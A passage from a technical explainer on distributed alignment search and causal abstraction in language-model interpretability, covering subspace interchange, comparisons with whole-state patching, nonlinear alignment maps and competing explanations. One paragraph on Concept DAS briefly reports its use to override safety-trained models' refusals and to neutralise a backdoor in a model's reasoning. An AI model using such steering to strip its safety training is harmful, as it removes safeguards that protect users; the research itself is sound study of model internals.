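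On the price-tagging task, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. Prompts with the exact combination of values needed were rare in the dataset, so Grant and colleagues had to generate one for each swap. They also tested a version that applies only to the trained subspaces and replaces the DAS loss. On synthetic data with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. It also worked better than the DAS loss when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

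The evidence for better generalisation comes only from this synthetic task. The loss also penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss seems more useful for choosing between subspaces with similar IIA than as a guarantee.

### Checks for a trained subspace

Anyone who has trained a subspace can look for an unused pathway with a few inexpensive checks:

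1. Prefer the residual stream to the hidden units of an MLP block. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.
2. Swap the whole activation at the same site. If this does nothing while the subspace has a large effect, the subspace may be separating parts that normally change together.
3. Inside an MLP block, use the output matrix to split each direction into its read and unread parts. Swap the read part alone, and report whether it was rescaled.
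4. Plot natural activations along the read part. If the variable's values overlap there but separate along the unread part, the direction resembles the mix in the toy network.
5. Repeat the swap with attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses this to measure how much of an effect comes from redirected attention.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its swaps partly by working in the residual stream. Its method also looks for subspaces that share little information with each other, regardless of their effect on the output. This should help, because the two mixes that cancel in the toy network both contain x, so they share information.

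Researchers also commonly compare patched activations with natural ones. In experiments on Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found cosines above 0.99 between activations before and after an intervention, and length ratios between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosines ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. A cosine of 0.992 would be above 0.99 but outside the natural range, so that bound is too loose to show that every patched activation was typical. When natural activations are nearly parallel, it makes sense to subtract their average before computing cosines. The study's stronger argument is that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several token positions, but only one position had the effect.

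Grant and colleagues propose a procedure that also tests whether a divergence matters:

1. Find the natural activations closest to the patched one, among those with the intended value of the variable.
2. Fit a low-dimensional plane through them with principal component analysis, and project the patched activation onto it.
3. Subtract the projection from the patched activation. The remainder is the divergence.
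4. Add this remainder to many natural activations and measure how much the output changes.

If the output hardly changes for any of them, the divergence is probably harmless. The natural activations should come from varied prompts, including some unlike the training pairs, because a hidden pathway may affect the answer only in certain contexts.

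## When a subspace changes the output more than the whole activation does

In published results, swapping a subspace often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation, even though the activation contains that subspace. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that carries sentiment in Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts were film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and they measured the share of the log-odds difference between a positive and a negative review that a swap transferred. Copying the entire layer would have scored 100% on this measure. A DAS direction scored 109.8% at its best layer, compared with 73.9% for the difference of means and 71.1% for a probe.

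Other results show the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues trained a residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. In CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz investigate whether this excess comes from the network or from the training objective.

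### A reference that involves no training

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the output as the log-odds of the source's answer against the base's answer. The total effect, T, is the change in these log-odds when the source input replaces the base input. The effect of whole-state patching at a site, G, is a good reference because this patching requires no training and transfers only what the model computed at that site on the source input.

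G always equals T at two kinds of site. They are equal when a complete layer is patched at all token positions at once (in prompts of equal length), because the later layers receive no other input that differs between the two runs. They are also equal at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token, from which the model computes the next word.

At any other site, we have to measure G. It is often smaller than T, because the other positions still hold values from the base run. For example, when two reviews differ in both the adjective and the verb, patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produces about half of T. G can also be larger than T. In Pythia-410M, patching both words at one middle layer produced 122% of T. We should therefore compare a learned direction at such a site with G.

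### Why one part can exceed the whole

We saw earlier that swapping a direction d changes the output by about (d·w)(d·Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions, d₁ to dₙ, and add up their effects:

Σ (dᵢ·w)(dᵢ·Δ) = w·Δ

The left side is the dot product of w and Δ written in rotated coordinates, and the right side is the first-order effect of adding all of Δ, as whole-state patching does. To first order, the effects of a subspace and of everything outside it add up to the effect of the whole activation. The subspace's effect therefore exceeds that of the whole exactly when the rest of the activation moves the output in the opposite direction.

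Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions with Δ = (1, 0), so the source differs from the base only in the first coordinate, and w = (1, 1), so the output depends on both coordinates.

| What the swap copies | Vector added to the base | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the gradient, (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
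| Halfway between them, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The remainder, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the halfway direction has the largest effect because it raises the second number by 0.354, even though that number is the same in both inputs. Patching the remainder lowers it by the same amount, so whole-state patching leaves it unchanged. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the variable better, because the variable varies along (1, 0), and patching that direction has a smaller effect.

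For one pair, the ratio between the best direction's effect and the whole effect depends only on the angle θ between w and Δ:

ratio = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still has one. The dormant pathway in the previous section has this geometry.

A real search uses the same direction for many pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ) over the pairs. The sum of M's diagonal is the effect of whole-state patching, and its largest eigenvalue is the largest effect any single direction can have. In the example, M has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The proof checker Lean has verified these first-order results.

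The rest of the activation can also legitimately reduce the subspace's effect on the output. In the AND network, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, exchanging the first input raises the output by 1.28, exchanging the second lowers it by 0.60, and exchanging both raises it by only 0.68. DAS should change the output more than whole-state patching here, because the counterfactual label requires the second input to keep its base value. The comparison is therefore informative only when the label is the source's own answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, and it is cleanest when the base and source differ only in the variable.

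### What each loss rewards

The network determines how large an effect a direction can have, but the training objective determines which direction the search selects. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide objectives into three kinds:

- Effect-seeking objectives keep rewarding a larger effect.
- Target-aimed objectives are lowest at a particular effect.
- Representation-only objectives ignore the effect of the swap. Probes, the difference of means and PCA belong here.

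Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS and the one Mueller and colleagues use in MIB, in practice favors directions with a larger effect on the output, even when that effect exceeds the effect of patching the whole state. Suppose the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.7 on the source input. Patching the whole state at the readout reproduces this probability, for a loss of 0.36. A direction that raises the probability to 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11, and the loss reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Tigges and colleagues trained with the logit difference itself, which has no upper limit.

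A squared error with target T increases again once the effect exceeds T. In the two-dimensional example, a target of 1 rules out the halfway direction, but (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) both reach the target exactly, so even a perfect match doesn't identify the variable's direction.

A single direction may also be unable to reach the target. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) in one pair and both (0, 1) in another. Patching the whole state then has an average effect of 1, while patching along any single direction has an average effect of 0.5.

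### Fourteen models, measured at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included the 29 from CausalGym, 25 from RAVEL, and others on sentiment, grammar and the recipient of a gift. The researchers excluded combinations of model and task with too few test pairs or no clear total effect, which left 1,168. In each, they trained one direction at the readout with several losses, always from the same three starting points.

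With cross-entropy, the direction's effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With a squared error aimed at T, the direction ended a median of 3.0% away from T. The sizes differed between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Cases | Median effect with cross-entropy, as a multiple of T | Median distance from T with squared error |
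|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 404 | 2.79 | 2.4% |
| Sentiment templates | 118 | 3.35 | 8.4% |
| RAVEL | 270 | 2.35 | 3.7% |
| Gift recipient, two names | 13 | 1.80 | 0.5% |
| Gift recipient, twenty names | 13 | 0.16 | 83.1% |

The angle formula accounts well for the size of the excess. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the change in the activation and the gradient was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect of about 3.3 times T. Tanyel and Ayvaz could predict the largest achievable effect before training any direction, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which compresses its final logits and so fits the first-order theory less well.

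They also considered whether a second feature might explain the excess by counteracting the target, as in the AND network. CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". When only the number changed, the effect was still above T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, but not some other feature of plural words.

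Testing on held-out pairs doesn't remove the excess if the extra push is the same for every input. On new templates for the two-name task, the effect of cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 13 cases. The effect was smaller when the test data differed more from the training data. A direction trained on film reviews had a median effect of 0.83 T on other kinds of text about feelings and opinions.

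The excess also grew with model size. Within the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, DAS's effect relative to T rose by a median of 16% to 29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes. A larger DAS score in a larger model therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a clearer representation.

### Higher ranks and cases without an excess

Adding directions doesn't solve the problem. Those beyond the first added almost no effect, and the theory explains why in tasks with two answers. When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect is the same for every k below the full width, because the extra directions can be perpendicular to the gradient and add nothing.

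Tanyel and Ayvaz also tried swapping everything except one trained direction. The effect was significantly above T in 1,129 of the 1,149 cases where they had found that it could exceed T. In this experiment, the search only has to find the one direction whose swap reduces the effect and leave it out.

In the task with twenty names, however, different pairs need different answers, so no single direction works for all of them. DAS reached only about a fifth of T with one direction (k = 1), but 1.13 to 1.60 times T with 16. A search at k = 1 can therefore miss an excess over T that appears in a larger subspace.

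Training with cross-entropy also left the effect below T in some tasks where a larger effect was possible. In nearly all of these, the base's answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering that probability further would raise the log-odds but barely change the probability of the correct answer, so it would hardly reduce the cross-entropy loss.

### Inside the network

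Most searches take place at earlier layers, where G has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it on 78 tasks in the six smallest models, at every second layer and in every part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

Much of the extra effect came from redirected attention. A word's activation affects both what information the last token can take from it and how much attention the last token gives it. Attention weights respond sharply to the underlying scores. If a word receives 1% of the attention, raising its score by 4.6 increases its share to about half. A learned direction can combine the difference between the inputs with a direction that affects the attention score, and so increase attention to a word that would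 receive little under whole-state patching.

Freezing all later attention weights at their values from the base run measures this contribution. Across all sites, freezing removed 58% of the excess but left 90% of the effect of whole-state patching. In one Qwen2.5-0.5B example, DAS at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.86 T, which fell to 0.09 T with attention frozen, the same as the effect of whole-state patching there. At the readout, freezing attention makes no difference because no attention follows.

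At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route. Most of the effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T. On a heat map, such sites could look like steps in the model's computation.

The results here also depended on the target. Training with a squared error toward T still produced effects a median of 0.09 T above G, because most sites transmit only part of the total effect. When the target was G instead, the learned effects stayed close to G.

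Swapping along a direction can change the output more than patching the whole state does, even when the direction wasn't trained. Summed over the sites, excluding the gift-recipient tasks, swapping along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between those two had 2.11 times the effect. The excess comes from the choice of direction, and training with a loss that rewards a larger effect is one way to choose such a direction.

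### Concept DAS

Steering methods face a similar problem, since a loss that only rewards the desired output can push a model into unnatural text. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, developed Concept DAS (CDAS) to avoid this. It keeps the subspace interchange but replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two next-token distributions: p, from the base run after the swap, and q, from the unaltered source run. With m as the average of p and q, and KL as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss is

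JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the earlier example, suppose "terrible" has a probability of 0.7 on the source and one other word has the remaining 0.3. Raising the probability of "terrible" to 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.36 to 0.11 but raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0 to 0.03.

A swap can move the model toward a concept or away from it, depending on which input is the source. The size of the change also comes from the data, so CDAS needs less tuning than methods that add a direction with a chosen strength. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always outperform methods trained on preferences between outputs, and Bao and colleagues describe it as a complement to them. They also report that it may benefit more from larger models. In two case studies, they used CDAS to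 override the refusals of safety-trained models and to neutralise a backdoor in a model's written reasoning. In both, it steered the models systematically and preserved their general usefulness.

The loss solves only part of the problem of locating variables. Tanyel and Ayvaz used it at the readout and measured median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 T, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. Inside the network, the target is still the source run's final output rather than the site's own contribution, so matching that output distribution doesn't guarantee that the model normally produces it through the chosen site. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS was off-route at 3,720, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

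### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site. They use a slightly stricter reference than G, because a site may matter only in combination with another. This reference, G*, is the larger of two values: the effect of patching the site alone, and the effect it adds when one other part of the sentence in the same layer is patched too. They choose the other part on the training pairs and measure the effect on the test pairs. The check has three steps:

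1. Measure G* with a confidence interval. For a complete layer or the readout, it equals T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G*. If the ratio is significantly above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as additional evidence about the site.
3. If G* isn't significantly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site. If the learned effect is significantly above both zero and G*, the site is off-route.

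They also repeat the learned swap at every site with attention frozen. The table shows results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of T. All rows except the last use the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it".

| Site | DAS effect | G* | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
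| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 0.01 |
| "very" in another template, layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

The DAS effect for "cherished" in layer 10 is larger than for "sweet" in layer 8, but the network transmits far more through "sweet". A direction patched alone can have a smaller effect than the site has together with another word, so the ratio of 0.62 in the first row isn't evidence against DAS.

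The check first searches the training pairs for the best second part of the sentence. It then needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released OwnEffect, a library that runs the check on directions from any method.

Reporting only IIA does not always avoid this problem. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, DAS also had significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching. But when both methods get every pair right, their IIA is the same even if their effects differ. Recording the log-odds as well as IIA is therefore useful, provided the source's answer is the counterfactual label.

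### CausalGym and the sentiment direction reconsidered

In the CausalGym results, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the size of the Pythia model. Arora and colleagues included whole-state patching in their detailed tables, under the name "vanilla", but not in the main ranking. If we take whole-state patching as the reference, a method that scores well below DAS may still recover everything the network transmits through a site.

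Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a mistake in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences. The swap matters only when the relevant parts of the two sentences have different numbers of tokens, but it affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on the five smallest Pythia models. The simpler methods then did much better than the original ranking suggests. The difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the score of whole-state patching, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

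For the "any" task in Pythia-1B, whole-state patching confirmed the route that Arora and colleagues found through the sentence. But in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching was most effective at "has", DAS still produced an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the sentence's first word, "No", compared with at most 0.06 T from whole-state patching there. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. A reader of the DAS map alone might wrongly conclude that the model still relies on "No" in those layers.

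The sentiment score of 109.8% is a weaker example of an excess than it appears. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4B from three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The test used fewer than 30 prompts, and the score was the best of 24 layers. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but tested it at every position, so training did not directly optimize the effect that the score measures. Of seven models, only Pythia-410M scored far above 100%, at 198.8%, but its interval included 100% after a correction for the small sample.

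### What the comparison can't establish

The theory is a first-order approximation and is much less accurate inside the network than at the readout. Trained directions exceeded its predicted maximum at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites, mostly by changing attention. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the approximation, because both effects were measured in actual runs of the model. But G* covers at most two parts of a sentence, and only the last token of each, so it can miss a variable that the model spreads more widely. The experiments inside the network also used only single directions, mostly in models with up to a billion parameters, and none of the models was instruction-tuned.

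A large effect is weak evidence that a subspace carries the variable, but an effect larger than the whole activation's doesn't show that the subspace is wrong. DAS may have found the right variable together with a component that strengthens its effect. The GPT-2 direction in the residual stream, which did well in the previous section's tests, may be an example.

A ratio of one doesn't rule out a problem either. In the toy network from the previous section, the suspicious mix of a disconnected and a dormant unit has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing the sizes of the two effects would not have revealed anything unusual.

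## Why the alignment map is kept linear

DAS searches only among rotations, but the theory behind it allows far more. In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues defined the subspace interchange for any invertible alignment map φ:

h_new = φ⁻¹[ (I − M) φ(h_b) + M φ(h_s) ]

As before, M selects the coordinates that come from the source. The original paper assumed that φ is a rotation and noted that invertible, differentiable non-linear maps would also be well defined but harder to implement efficiently. The more important reason for the restriction, given in later work, is that if φ can be any invertible map, a perfect IIA reveals almost nothing about the network.

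### What an invertible map can hide

An invertible map loses no information, so the theory treats the re-expressed network as the same system in different coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an odd example, a circuit that decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The circuit stores whether the left pair is equal and the final answer, but never whether the right pair is equal. Because those two values determine whether the right pair is equal, an invertible map can replace the stored answer with that fact. In the new coordinates, the circuit first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results.

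It is debatable whether the circuit really uses that algorithm, so Geiger, Harding and Icard define "implements an algorithm" relative to a chosen class of maps. DAS tests only rotations, and the same network could pass or fail with another class of maps.

### The proof, premise by premise

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on φ, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. The proof has five premises:

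1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. For transformers with random initial weights, this holds with probability one.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it. Networks with large vocabularies can violate this in theory but rarely seem to in practice.
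4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

For one variable at one layer, premises 1 and 2 let us choose a φ that gives every natural activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the other coordinates identify the base. No input produces such a mixed code, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activation. The mixed code identifies both inputs, so it also determines the counterfactual label. By premise 3, we can choose an unused activation that makes the network output this label. Swaps between identical inputs change nothing, and premise 5 covers them.

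We can do this for the small AND network from earlier sections, with an algorithm that the network doesn't use. The algorithm stores whether the two inputs differ, and returns True if they are the same and the first input is 1. We number the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. φ maps the natural activation for each pair to that pair's number, repeated twice, so the activation for (1, 0) becomes (3, 3). The swap replaces the first number.

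| Base | Source | Label | Code after the swap | Activation chosen for this code | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | True | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 1.2, True |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False | (2, 4) | (0, −1) | −2.8, False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | True | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | 2.2, True |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | False | (1, 2) | (0, −2) | −3.8, False |

Filling in the other codes the same way gives an IIA of 1.00 on all sixteen pairs. The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to output both answers.

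No rotation could do this, whatever the subspace dimension. In the first two rows, the source differs from the base only in its first input, which changes from 1 to 0. A subspace interchange would add the same vector to both base activations and, because this network's output is linear, change both outputs by the same amount. But the first output has to rise from −0.52 to above 0, and the second has to fall from 0.08 to 0 or below. Success with a linear map is informative because such a map can fail.

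### Flexible maps on models that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a RevNet, a neural network that repeatedly adds a learned function of one half of a vector to the other half. Subtraction can undo every step, so the map is invertible.

The language-model experiments used the gift-recipient task. The hypothesised variable was whether the giver was the first or second of the two people introduced. Each search trained on a million swaps, each of which exchanged half of the coordinates at a middle layer.

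Of the four Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. With a RevNet as the alignment map, the IIA was perfect in all four models before they were trained, when none of them could do the task. The RevNet also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which still can't do the task.

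The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. The results for its checkpoints depended on how flexible the map was:

| Alignment map | Before the model learns the task | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 | Near-perfect |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Lower | Perfect |
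| Rotation | Low, like the model's accuracy | Nearly perfect |

The equality task shows that flexible maps can also hide where a variable is. With a rotation, IIA fell sharply by the third layer of the trained network, as in the original DAS experiments. IIA was close to perfect in every layer when the map was a ten-layer RevNet, so it no longer showed where the relations were easy to access. On an untrained network, the most flexible maps still reached an IIA above 0.80.

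The RevNet failed on the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 0.50 on new data and below 0.55 even on its 1.28 million training examples. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the RevNet reached an IIA above 0.99 on them. The required map probably exists, as the theorem implies, but is too complicated for this RevNet to fit on the full training set.

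Perhaps the most useful experiment tested networks whose algorithms were already known. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to store the second formula's. With a rotation as the alignment map, the correct formula scored perfectly in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one and 0.65 in the other. With a RevNet as the map, the difference almost vanished. Restricting the map to rotations therefore allowed the search to identify the right algorithm.

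### Rotations on untrained networks

A rotation can also succeed for the wrong reasons if it has enough dimensions. In the untrained equality networks, training the rotation raised the IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input.

Geiger and colleagues explain that more random neurons give the search more random mechanisms to exploit. They took the result as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result is reassuring for the small networks, but in the widest ones DAS could control the output even though the network had learned nothing.

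A language model activation with 4,096 numbers has more dimensions than many datasets have prompts. With 400 prompts, however we divide them into two groups, some direction will usually separate their activations. That direction might not affect the output, but DAS can mix it with one that does. This may be how DAS found effects in an untrained model in the CausalGym study, which used 400 training pairs per task.

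A wide activation alone doesn't guarantee a false success, however. In the Alpaca study, a search in a model with random weights barely beat the score for always guessing the most common label. Rotations trained on a million swaps also did poorly on the untrained Pythia model. The risk of a false success seems to depend on how wide the activation is compared with the variety of the data, so testing an untrained model as a control matters more when the search uses a few sentence templates than when it uses varied text.

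### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest response is to keep the map linear and state this as an assumption. The search still partly tests this assumption. A rotation that passes on new data is evidence that the variable is linearly accessible at that site, because the search could have failed. But a failed search doesn't show that the variable is absent, since the model might encode it non-linearly.

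The evidence for linearity in general is weaker than the number of successful studies suggests. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But they noted that the interpretability studies they list, on topics from arithmetic to syntax, all assume that linear maps will reveal the causal structure. Researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample.

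Non-linear representations exist in smaller networks. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. When a symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no set of perpendicular directions separates the positions. A linear map can still handle weekdays arranged on a circle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle.

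Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, provide newer evidence that individual neurons can have non-linear effects. They selected the 16 neurons in the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B that a first-order estimate ranked highest for translating English into French. They added varying amounts to sampled neurons and recorded the score (logit) of the correct word. The score didn't change in proportion to the amount added, and some of the neurons lowered it although the estimate predicted an increase. Neurons in different layers also interacted, so the best amount to add to one depended on the amount added to the other.

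These results don't refute a linear alignment map. DAS assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace, but it doesn't assume that later layers respond to the variable linearly, since it runs the model's actual upper layers after every swap. Interactions between layers are more of a problem, because a search at one site can't represent them. In the same study, changing 64 or fewer neurons was typically enough to make a model perform a task. When few neurons were changed, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better than choosing them all from one.

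Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. In the Pythia experiments, the simpler maps worked only after the model had learned the task, so the complexity a map needs seems informative. The difficulty is deciding how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older debate about how powerful a probe should be, which researchers never settled. Reporting the IIA for a series of maps, from a rotation to larger RevNets, therefore seems better than reporting it for only one. Méloux and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark tested causal abstraction metrics, recommend further restrictions, such as assigning each variable a separate part of the network and intervening on several variables at once. They say these reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it.

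We can also require the map to work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The result depends heavily on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and the RevNet scored perfectly on untrained models. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the RevNet failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet's IIA was still perfect, and the IIA of a rotation was reasonably high.

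This test rules out maps that memorise, but not maps that learn to solve the task. In the experiment with the two formulas, every test input consisted of new random vectors, and the RevNet still scored almost perfectly for the wrong formula, apparently because it had learned a general rule for computing the missing values. Testing generalisation is therefore a stronger safeguard for rotations, which can't compute such rules themselves, than for flexible maps.

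Finally, we can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. A high score on the copy is a clear warning that the search can succeed without anything the model has learned. A low score is harder to interpret, because training may create features that the search can exploit even if the model doesn't use them for the task. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one isn't a good correction, because the difference can be negative. With the RevNet, the two smallest Pythia models scored higher before training than after it. Where checkpoints are available, one from just before the model learns the task is a useful second control, because it already has many of the trained model's features.

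For most searches, the best approach seems to be to train a rotation, test it on new entities, and compare its results with those from an untrained copy of the model. If the rotation fails, a flexible map can still help check whether the information is present in another form, but its success shouldn't count as evidence that the model uses the variable.

### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed from simpler steps in many ways, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The researchers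 counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

They searched for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from an algorithm, they tried every group of neurons as the site of each intermediate value, and every way of translating the activations into true and false. For just two algorithms, they found 159 distinct alignments with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, and at more than one site.
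- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These searches used the neurons without a rotation, and allowing rotations can only add candidates.

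Some of these explanations don't conflict in a way that matters. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm at two sites as two incompatible explanations, but a network may store a value twice or carry it from layer to layer. Alpaca, for example, seems to copy the results of its price comparisons to the last token. Different algorithms that pass the test for the same network are a more serious problem, because they give conflicting accounts of what the network computes.

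Such tiny tasks also make ambiguity likely. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A richer task may therefore leave fewer explanations, but larger networks can still have many. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the alternatives in a language model, so we don't know how many a typical DAS result has.

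Someone who wants to control a model's answers can use any subspace that works reliably on new inputs, even if rival algorithms also pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. A researcher who claims that the model uses a particular algorithm also has to test plausible rivals and report which ones passed.

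## Case studies: calendar arithmetic, pronouns, quantities and points of view

Four studies from 2026 apply these steps together to language models. The checks they ran differ a lot, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Adding months in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6, and then convert 14 to February. Language models often represent the months as points on a circle, but Llama doesn't seem to find the answer by moving halfway around it.

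Their causal model turns the input month into a number, adds the offset (the number of months to move forward), and converts the sum back into a month. They searched for the input month, the offset and the output month separately. In one of their examples, the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April":

| Copied from the source | Calculation | Counterfactual label |
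|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 2 = 6 | June |
| Input month | 10 + 2 = 12 | December |
| Offset | 4 + 6 = 10 | October |
| Output month | 10 + 6 = 16, and 16 − 12 = 4 | April |

To test whether a subspace encodes the input month, the experimenter swaps the subspace's contents at the prompt's last token in layer 18, just before the MLP block. The swap counts as a success if Llama answers "December".

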